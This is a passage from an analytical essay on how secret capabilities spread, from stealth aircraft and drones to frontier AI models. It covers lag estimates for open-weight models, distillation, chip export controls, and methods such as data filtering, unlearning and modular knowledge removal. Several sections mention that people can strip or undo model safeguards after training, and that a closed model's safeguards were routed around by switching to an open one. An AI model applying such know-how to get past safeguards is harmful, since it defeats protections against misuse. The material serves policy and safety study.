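| Have Blue (experimental) | United States | December 1977 | – |
| F-117 | United States | June 1981 | 1983 |
| F-22 | United States | September 1997 | 2005 |
| Su-57 | Russia | January 2010 | 2020 |
| J-20 | China | January 2011 | 2017 |

In August 1980, less than three years after Have Blue first flew, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States could build aircraft that radar could not easily detect. The F-117 remained officially secret until November 1988, more than seven years after its first flight. Von Neumann's half decade falls between those two periods. But a Russian counterpart did not fly until 32 years after Have Blue, and a Chinese one did not fly until 33 years after.

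The basic theory of stealth came from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who in 1962 published a method for calculating how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971, and a few years later Lockheed's engineers used it in a computer program that predicted the radar echo of a whole aircraft made of flat panels. Soviet designers could read Ufimtsev in the original, but they had no stealth aircraft when the Soviet Union collapsed. Engineers could use his equations to calculate what a given shape would reflect, but they still had to work out how to make that shape fly, how to manufacture it precisely enough and how to keep its skin intact on a working airfield.

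Serbian forces shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft in 1999, and Chinese agents reportedly bought pieces of the wreck. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers in China steal data on military aircraft, including the F-22 and the newer F-35. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) argues that stolen designs would hardly be enough for a rival to build an equally advanced aircraft, which also takes expertise in aerodynamics, materials, electronics and engines. China's J-20 first flew years after some of these thefts, so the data may have saved time, but nobody outside the programme can say how much.

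### Does complexity protect the leader?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli offer a general explanation for this delay. They argue that weapons have become so complex that latecomers have lost most of the advantage of being able to copy what works and skip the leader's mistakes. Many scholars of international relations assume that latecomers have this advantage, and the Gillis accept that they did around 1900. Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-built warships in 1905, and by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British equivalents.

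A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Problems arise where components affect one another, so the number of problems grows faster than the number of components. Three hundred parts can form about 45,000 pairs, and 300,000 parts about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has grown even faster. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis treat 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as a relatively small error rate. At that rate, the F-22 would have about 10,000 defects and the F-35 about 33,000.

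Stolen plans for such a weapon are therefore of little use to a country without an advanced industry of its own. The country also needs experience that the plans do not contain, much of it the kind of tacit knowledge whose absence slowed the builders of copied atomic bombs. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis pointed to China's weakness in jet engines, aerospace software and stealth. An error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter in a modern jet engine, and only a handful of companies can make such engines.

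The Gillis compared China's attempt to match the F-22 with Germany's attempt to match HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. Germany commissioned its first equivalent in 1909, about three years later. China's J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22. The longer delay fits their argument, but two cases cannot show that complexity caused it.

Robert Farley, a scholar of military affairs, suggested in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that policy may cause some of the delay that the Gillis attribute to complexity, since Western export controls and intellectual property law keep key technologies from Chinese firms. If complexity were enough to prevent copying, governments would hardly need treaties against proliferation. Farley also thought the Gillis had neglected the arms trade, through which a country can get weapons it could not build.

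China's progress since 2019 more directly challenges the Gillis' conclusion that China would not easily imitate America's most advanced weapons any time soon. By 2025 outside analysts estimated that China had built more than 300 J-20s, while the United States had bought 187 operational F-22s before it closed the production line. China replaced the J-20's Russian engines with its own. It has also launched a second stealth fighter, the J-35, from an aircraft carrier, and in December 2024 observers photographed two new tailless combat aircraft flying over Chinese cities.

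None of this proves that the J-20 is as good as the F-22. A photograph cannot show how much radar energy an aircraft reflects or how reliable its engines are. The record is consistent with part of the Gillis' theory, since China caught up only after decades of investment in the industrial base the Gillis thought it needed. But this suggests that complexity delays a rich and determined country by perhaps two or three decades, rather than giving lasting protection. Their account of why copying is slow has held up better than their prediction of how long the American lead would last.

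The Gillis' record on drones is more mixed. In a 2016 article they argued that drone warfare would not spread quickly, because effective drones are hard to build and need a large supporting organisation, and even Britain, France and Germany had struggled with them. They were right about the most advanced types. But simpler drones are worth having even if they can't match the Reaper. Turkey's drone industry has since supplied 23 countries with their first armed drones, and volunteers in Ukraine have assembled usable ones at kitchen tables.

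### Cost and organisation

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), predicts that the spread of an innovation depends on how much money adopters need to buy or build it and how much they must change the way they recruit, train and fight. An expensive weapon that fits existing habits should spread among rich countries. A cheap but disruptive one should suit young or flexible organisations, which have less to unlearn. Few countries will adopt a weapon that is both expensive and disruptive, such as the aircraft carrier, and the others may look for an ally instead.

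The theory fits stealth fighters well. They are extremely expensive, but an air force that already flies fighters does not have to reorganise to use them. They should therefore spread among wealthy states, and they have. Nearly twenty countries besides the United States have bought or ordered the F-35, although hardly any of them could build one. Russia had the theory behind stealth and long experience of building fighters, but too little money after 1991, and it has produced only a few dozen Su-57s.

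In Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016), the political scientist Sarah Kreps distinguished the United States and a few allies, which had the satellites and foreign bases to strike across the world, from buyers of Chinese drones that could operate only a few hundred miles from their controllers. Few countries have the global system, which is expensive and needs a large organisation. The short-range version is cheap enough for Burkina Faso. First-person-view drones cost even less but require thousands of pilots, workshops near the front and constant design changes. Ukraine, under attack and short of shells, created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024. Richer armies at peace have been slower to adapt, as the theory would predict.

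The theory is hard to test because organisational capacity is difficult to measure before a group adopts a weapon. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF object that Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as a sign of its flexibility, when its size would be a better one. If analysts infer flexibility from the fact that an organisation adopted a weapon, the theory cannot be proved wrong. It also explains less about supply. In *Who's prone to drone*, Horowitz and colleagues found that threats such as terrorism do not fully explain who obtains armed drones. Acquisitions jumped after 2011, when China started selling armed drones, and no buyer had to become richer or better organised first.

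### What actually spreads

Components that civilians also want spread most easily. Canada suspended exports of the TB2's targeting camera in October 2020, after Azerbaijan used the drone against Armenia. Turkey replaced the camera with one of its own and exported more drones than before. The Shahed's engine is a copy of a German light-aircraft engine, and investigators have found ordinary commercial chips from Western companies in the drone's wreckage.

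Complete weapons spread when somebody is willing to sell them, but a buyer may not be able to use what it receives. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2025), which covers medium-altitude, long-endurance drones, lists several disappointing purchases. Iraq received Chinese drones in 2015, and by 2019 a US military report suggested that only one still worked. Jordan was so dissatisfied with its six drones that it put them up for sale. Niger received Turkish drones in 2022, before it had finished the base or trained the crews. In 2020, Azerbaijan's drones went into action within months of being ordered, but Turkish contractors may have been flying them. The count of 48 states that own armed drones therefore overstates how many can fight effectively with them.

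A country that has a complete aircraft may still be unable to build another like it. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone, largely intact. It soon displayed aircraft of the same shape. When one entered Israeli airspace in February 2018, the Israeli air force tracked it and shot it down. Iran had copied the shape, but probably not the materials and precision that made the original hard to detect.

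By 2021 Turkey was the world's largest exporter of military drones, with an industry it had built up in about a decade using many parts that anyone could buy. The United States expelled it from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey's own stealth fighter, the KAAN, first flew only in February 2024, with American engines. A country that cannot buy a stealth fighter has to learn to build one without the kind of hobby market that exists for drones.

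## The spread of frontier AI capability

AI models are much easier to copy than stealth aircraft. A company makes a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts text and carries out tasks well. The weights are stored in a computer file. A trillion weights of one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model as well as its maker can.

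Companies with frontier models, the most capable at a given time, mostly keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Other companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one is a rough test of von Neumann's estimate that secrets last half a decade.

### How a rival catches up

Some of the knowledge needed to build frontier models is public. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models now use. Companies have since said less about their best models, but launching a product still reveals a good deal. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of this reasoning and did not explain in detail how it trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released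 R1, a model of the same kind, along with its weights and a description of the method. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that R1 came 130 days after the first closed model to reach the same score. As with the atomic bomb, rivals gained a lot just from knowing that the approach worked.

Researchers also take tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Other developers work out the methods themselves, as university cryptographers did in the 1970s, and they need not be large companies. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its developer, Z.ai of Beijing (formerly Zhipu),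 had revenue of only $105 million in 2025.

A rival can also train on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. The rival asks the better model many questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce the same text. This requires customer accounts but no access to the weights. Anthropic has found almost 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it suspects were distillation attempts, possibly by Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The Chinese companies denied the accusations or did not comment. Developers can hide a model's reasoning and close suspicious accounts, but they still have to show customers the answers.

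Theft or a leak gives a rival the model itself. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. A developer may also publish the weights on purpose, after which it cannot withdraw the model, monitor its users or stop them from removing the safeguards.

### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI, an American research institute, combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch measured how far back it had to go to find a date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had averaged three months from January 2023 to October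 2025.

The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up, because the scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch AI put Kimi's score between about 148 and 159, so the two models may have been level. To allow for this uncertainty, it resampled the test results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would rise to six months.

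The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. The second test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as one released seven months before it. In AISI's tests of open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

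AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because there are few of them and they lack the active defenders a real company might have. It also did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance.

More recent figures vary widely. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, but its lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, so release-day figures tend to be lower than Epoch AI's average over every day. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag by the length of task a model can complete and got about 4.4 months.

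| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking, models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, two models of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task, September 2026 edition | 4.4 months |
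| Raschka | General capability, best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

These figures show no clear trend, since the lag measured by Epoch AI grew slightly while the lag measured by AISI shrank. They also probably understate the gap, because developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It cautions that outside companies hosting open-weight models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

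Closed models also exist before their public release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Those months count if the secrecy interval starts with the first working version. But even doubling AISI's upper figure of seven months and adding these seven gives only 21 months, about a third of von Neumann's five years.

A general score can also hide a large gap in the skill that matters for misuse. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. But in joint tests by AISI and CAISI, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One of the tests used 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, and measured how far a model got towards exploiting each one.

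Developers' own claims are a poor guide to how fast frontier capability spreads. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported Zhipu's claim in August that its new GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the same model six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an Epoch AI index of hacking skill. That places it level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Open-weight models had therefore matched the earlier, steadier progress within months, but AISI warns that this does not predict how soon they will match those jumps.

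### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) include threefold and sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, with wide uncertainty. The table applies both rates to a capability that initially costs $100 million to train.

| Years later | Cost if efficiency triples yearly | Cost if it rises sixfold yearly |
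|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $460,000 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $77,000 |

At the slower rate, a medium-sized company could afford the capability after four years, and at the faster rate a prosperous individual could. Secrecy about AI would be temporary partly because other people could eventually train an equivalent model themselves, even if every developer kept its weights secret.

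The same gains also help the leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, which lets more people afford a given capability, from a performance effect, which gives everyone more capability for the same money. A company that spends $100 million in year four gets capability that would have cost $8.1 billion at the start, or $130 billion at the faster rate. The company that spends the most therefore tends to reach each new capability first, even as older ones spread.

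A lead in AI capability matters more in some situations than others. A bank with a better model than thieves have can find its own weak points before they do. But a model good enough to help someone make a dangerous virus can still do harm even if someone else has a better one.

Falling computing requirements explain only part of how fast open-weight models have caught up. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 trillion trillion operations to train, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only slightly lower. At Ho and colleagues' rates, the computing needed would have fallen by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.3 in that time. Distillation, more efficient design, tuning to the tests and errors in the estimates may each account for some of the difference.

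Running an open-weight model is cheap too. One long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the prices AISI used. A group with little money can therefore afford many failed attempts.

### Chip export controls

American policy tries to limit the spread of frontier AI mainly through export controls on hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Chips are thus a bit like enriched uranium, a scarce item without which knowledge is of limited use. But the controls restrict who can get the chips rather than how they are used, so a Chinese hospital loses access along with the Chinese army.

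The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed the chip export controls in October 2022. BIS says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800.

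At first, a chip needed a licence only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut this speed to 400 and sold the slower chip in China as the A800. Later revisions have mostly closed gaps of this kind.

| Date | Change | Gap it was meant to close |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Dropped the test of link speed | Chips with slower links but full processing power |
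| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Chinese companies importing memory for their own chips |
| January 2025 | Asked chip factories and packagers to check their customers more closely | Chinese designers ordering advanced chips abroad |
| November 2026 | Required licences for large-scale remote use of chips | Chinese companies renting chips in other countries |

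The December 2024 rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Their stated goal was therefore the kind of temporary military gain that von Neumann thought secrecy could provide. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) followed the discovery that TSMC had made chips that ended up in Huawei's AI processors. But in December 2025 President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200, which is much more powerful than the A100, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

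Smugglers also get chips past export controls, though outsiders know little about how many. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a customer that American officials had reportedly considered blacklisting.

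Renting chips was simpler for Chinese developers than smuggling them. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that until November 2026 the controls applied to shipments to about 40 countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. A Chinese developer could still use chips over the internet if somebody else owned them. BIS (2026) issued a new rule to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries.

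Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that linked data centres are counted together and existing ones have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence too. The rule also covers remote computing used to train models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, so officials have also made a small distinction by purpose.

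An Nvidia H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 of them. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, those chips could do the final training of a model like Kimi K2.5 in about seven and a half months, not counting the experiments beforehand. If efficiency then tripled in a year, the same chips could train an equally good model in two and a half months. A fixed limit therefore permits more capability every year, and BIS will have to keep lowering it to get the same effect.

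The rule also abolished the only American export control on model weights, which the Biden administration had introduced in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That control covered the most powerful closed models and exempted published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it.

### Have the controls held China back?

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. US export controls on advanced chips were in force throughout this period, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them, because American companies also had more money and an earlier start.

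The clearest signs that the chip rule is having an effect are recent. Z.ai may delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, from late 2026 into 2027, and Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing abroad. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot also gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. Better defences against distillation are another reason for Z.ai's possible delay, so it is uncertain how much the chip rule contributed. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two weeks before the rule took effect, so its release isn't evidence of whether the rule works.

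Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could grow to nine months, but gives no source for the estimate. Its comparison of chips is more informative. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 50 quadrillion when running a model. Huawei's chip has half the memory and can read it at about a fifth of the speed. If its factories can produce enough chips, China could make up for weaker ones by using more of them, but this would need more electricity and more complicated software.

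The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to stop depending on American suppliers. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, much as Europe and China built their own navigation satellites rather than rely on GPS.

### Nonproliferation or preparation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for treating advanced AI somewhat like fissile material. They fear it will let small groups make biological weapons or attack power grids. The United States and China are rivals, but both have an interest in keeping such abilities from terrorists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore propose that governments track advanced chips, that companies protect their models' weights from theft, and that nobody publish the weights of the most dangerous models. Model safeguards would limit what ordinary customers could do.

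The plan's one real advantage is that few companies can train a model near the frontier, so governments have few to supervise. But a terrorist who downloads an open-weight model needs no training run and few chips. Tracking chips reduces this danger only if the companies that own the chips agree not to publish their models' weights, and the leading publishers of open weights are Chinese.

The United States government has found open-weight models hard to restrict. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, the White House suggested it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), which relays an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that 235 companies soon signed a letter against restricting open models. It also cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service offering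 many companies' models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in early July 2026. According to Mozilla, the government debated a ban and decided against it. A ban on American companies would not have stopped a criminal elsewhere from downloading the weights.

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that as a capability gets cheaper, a government trying to contain it has to watch more people, who need less and less equipment, until the surveillance becomes intolerable and still fails. Toner would focus on using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its general availability, to prepare defences. AISI similarly interprets its own figures as the time defenders have before others can use today's best hacking abilities without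 safeguards.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that a buffer of four to seven months is very short and that restrictions might lengthen it. This is a good argument for restrictions with few drawbacks, such as protecting weights from theft. It is a weaker argument for measures that need every developer to cooperate, because one company can end the buffer for everybody by publishing its weights.

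Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and propose relying mainly on making society more resilient. They argue that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from innocent ones. An email asking someone to open a link may be marketing or fraud, and a mail filter is better placed to detect fraud because it can check where the link leads. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone unprepared if one of them lost control of its model weights.

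An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supports part of their case. According to @IT, the company asked closed frontier models for help during the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM instead. Defenders need capable models that will discuss attacks. But the incident does not show that attackers should have them too, and tiered access, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public, could have met the same need.

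Resilience is also easier to build against some dangers than others. Software companies can often fix a known flaw within weeks, although many customers take far longer to install the fix. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, faster than any earlier vaccine. A lag of four to seven months is therefore useful to a bank's security team, but health services facing a new virus would need much of their equipment and staff in place before the lag began.

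## Separating harmful from useful capability inside an AI model

Chip controls and closed weights limit who has an AI model. A developer can also try to separate harmful from useful capabilities inside the model, so that it helps a vaccine researcher but not someone planning an attack. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, remove dangerous knowledge after training, or keep that knowledge and restrict what users can get from it.

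These methods are too new for anyone to know whether the separation will last longer than the decade von Neumann expected. But researchers can already test his claim that useful and harmful capabilities lie too close together to separate, by measuring how much useful capability a model loses when they remove the harmful kind.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A language model learns facts from its training text, so a developer can keep it from learning about a subject by removing documents on that subject before training, a method called data filtering.

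In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with and without documents related to biological threats. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evo 2, a biological model from the Arc Institute in California, is trained on DNA instead of text. Its developers left viruses that can infect human cells out of the training data, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

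| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 6.9 billion weights | "Medium", no figure given | Up to 40 billion weights |
| Left out | 8 to 9 per cent of documents in the stricter version | Documents that a classifier scored as harmful | Viruses that infect human cells |
| Harmful knowledge | Fell to the level of guessing on the harder test | Fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing gives 25 | Weaker predictions about human viruses |
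| Useful knowledge | No loss seen outside biology | No significant loss | Lost the same predictions, which medical researchers also need |
| Durability | Withstood further training on 300 million tokens | Not tested | Depends on what other developers include |

O'Brien and colleagues used a deliberately crude filter. A language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, and the filter deleted any training document that contained at least two of those terms. Many of the deleted documents were presumably harmless, since a word like "pathogen" also appears in ordinary medical texts. In a less strict version, a classifier (a program that sorts documents into categories) reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored nearly half of them. This filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing required for training.

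To measure the effect, they used the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work but harmless in themselves. One sample question is about the airborne spread of H5N1 among mammals, the subject of the two papers that the American biosecurity board wanted to redact in 2011.

The original test is easy to game. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added harder versions, including one that prevented the model from comparing the answers. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

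The filtered models still lacked the excluded knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training on biology text, or about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Earlier safeguards had withstood less than a tenth as much training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is still not a very large amount.

Filtering removes facts from a model but not its ability to understand them. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a passage can also read it, so the model may add little. That argument is more reassuring about a single fact than about a long project in which the model combines many. O'Brien and colleagues also see a benefit for companies that keep their weights private, which could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for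 trusted users only.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes less robust than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a crime, whereas a technical fact comes from a few documents that a developer can delete.

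Anthropic's experiment is weaker evidence. Its unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points, or a third. Because the unfiltered model had so little of the knowledge, the experiment cannot show how well filtering would work on a much more capable one.

The experiment showed how hard it is to define harmful text. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on artificial documents written by a language model. The most accurate was a large model following written instructions, but adding it to their filter slightly raised the score for harmful knowledge. They suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to define in simple instructions.

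Deleting a whole document is wasteful if only one passage is dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that developers can filter individual tokens instead, at reasonable cost and without perfect labels.

Evo 2 is the clearest example of how filtering training data can remove useful capability along with harmful capability. The model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life, so it remains useful for most of biology. But good predictions about human viruses could help a team studying which mutations might defeat a vaccine, as well as someone designing a dangerous virus. Excluding these viruses from the training data separated human virology from the rest of biology, but it made the model less useful for both purposes.

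Other developers have made similar choices. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without viral sequences, and that the web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules, refuses certain viral proteins. But one developer's exclusion does not stop another from using such data. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose training data include human pathogens. Their developers consider the risk much lower than with Evo because the models analyse sequences rather than write new ones.

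Outsiders cannot tell how much the largest language models depend on filtering. OpenAI has written that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such methods.

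Kyle O'Brien, the study's lead author, does not think filtering alone can make open-weight models safe. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien writes that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will not hold up as models become more capable. This is close to von Neumann's weaker claim that separations are possible but temporary.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Training a frontier model is so expensive that no developer wants to start again because it failed to filter out some dangerous documents. Unlearning tries to remove the dangerous knowledge from the finished model instead. "The WMDP Benchmark" (2024) gave researchers a common set of questions for testing whether this works. It also proposed an unlearning method that brought scores on those questions close to guessing, with little loss of general knowledge.

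Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, is a method of this kind.

1. The developer collects one set of texts on subjects the model should keep and another on subjects it should lose.
2. It runs both sets through the model and records the activations, the patterns of numbers that pass between the model's layers.
3. It trains small additions to the model with two aims. Harmless text should produce the same activations as before, and dangerous text should produce activations unrelated to the original ones.

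On ordinary tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. It did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model could not compare the answers. Unlike filtering, it also stopped the model from using a dangerous passage supplied with the question. Combining the two methods gave the best results overall.

But research up to 2026 has found that people able to modify a model can often undo safeguards added after training, which tend to suppress knowledge rather than erase it. A low test score therefore does not prove the knowledge is gone. This matters most for open-weight models.

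O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace knowledge with falsehoods by adding inaccurate documents about biological threats to the last phase of training. They found no convincing benefit over filtering, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

A developer can also plan for removal before training begins. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method called GRAM, developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds groups of artificial neurons, called modules, to every layer of the model, with one module for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the model can use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but training updates only the virology module. This concentrates virology knowledge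 in that module, which the developer can later delete or leave in for trusted customers.

Each module can be on or off, so a model with four modules has 16 (2⁴) possible versions. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version.

AE Studio and Anthropic tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. In models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. Deleting a module did not reduce general performance.

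However, the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a real task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Von Neumann made a similar argument about all technology.

### Restricting what users can do

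Companies selling frontier models rely mainly on safeguards that leave dangerous knowledge in the model. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and use classifiers to check conversations and block dangerous ones. They also offer tiered access, with fewer restrictions for vetted users.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how Fable's safeguards against hacking work.

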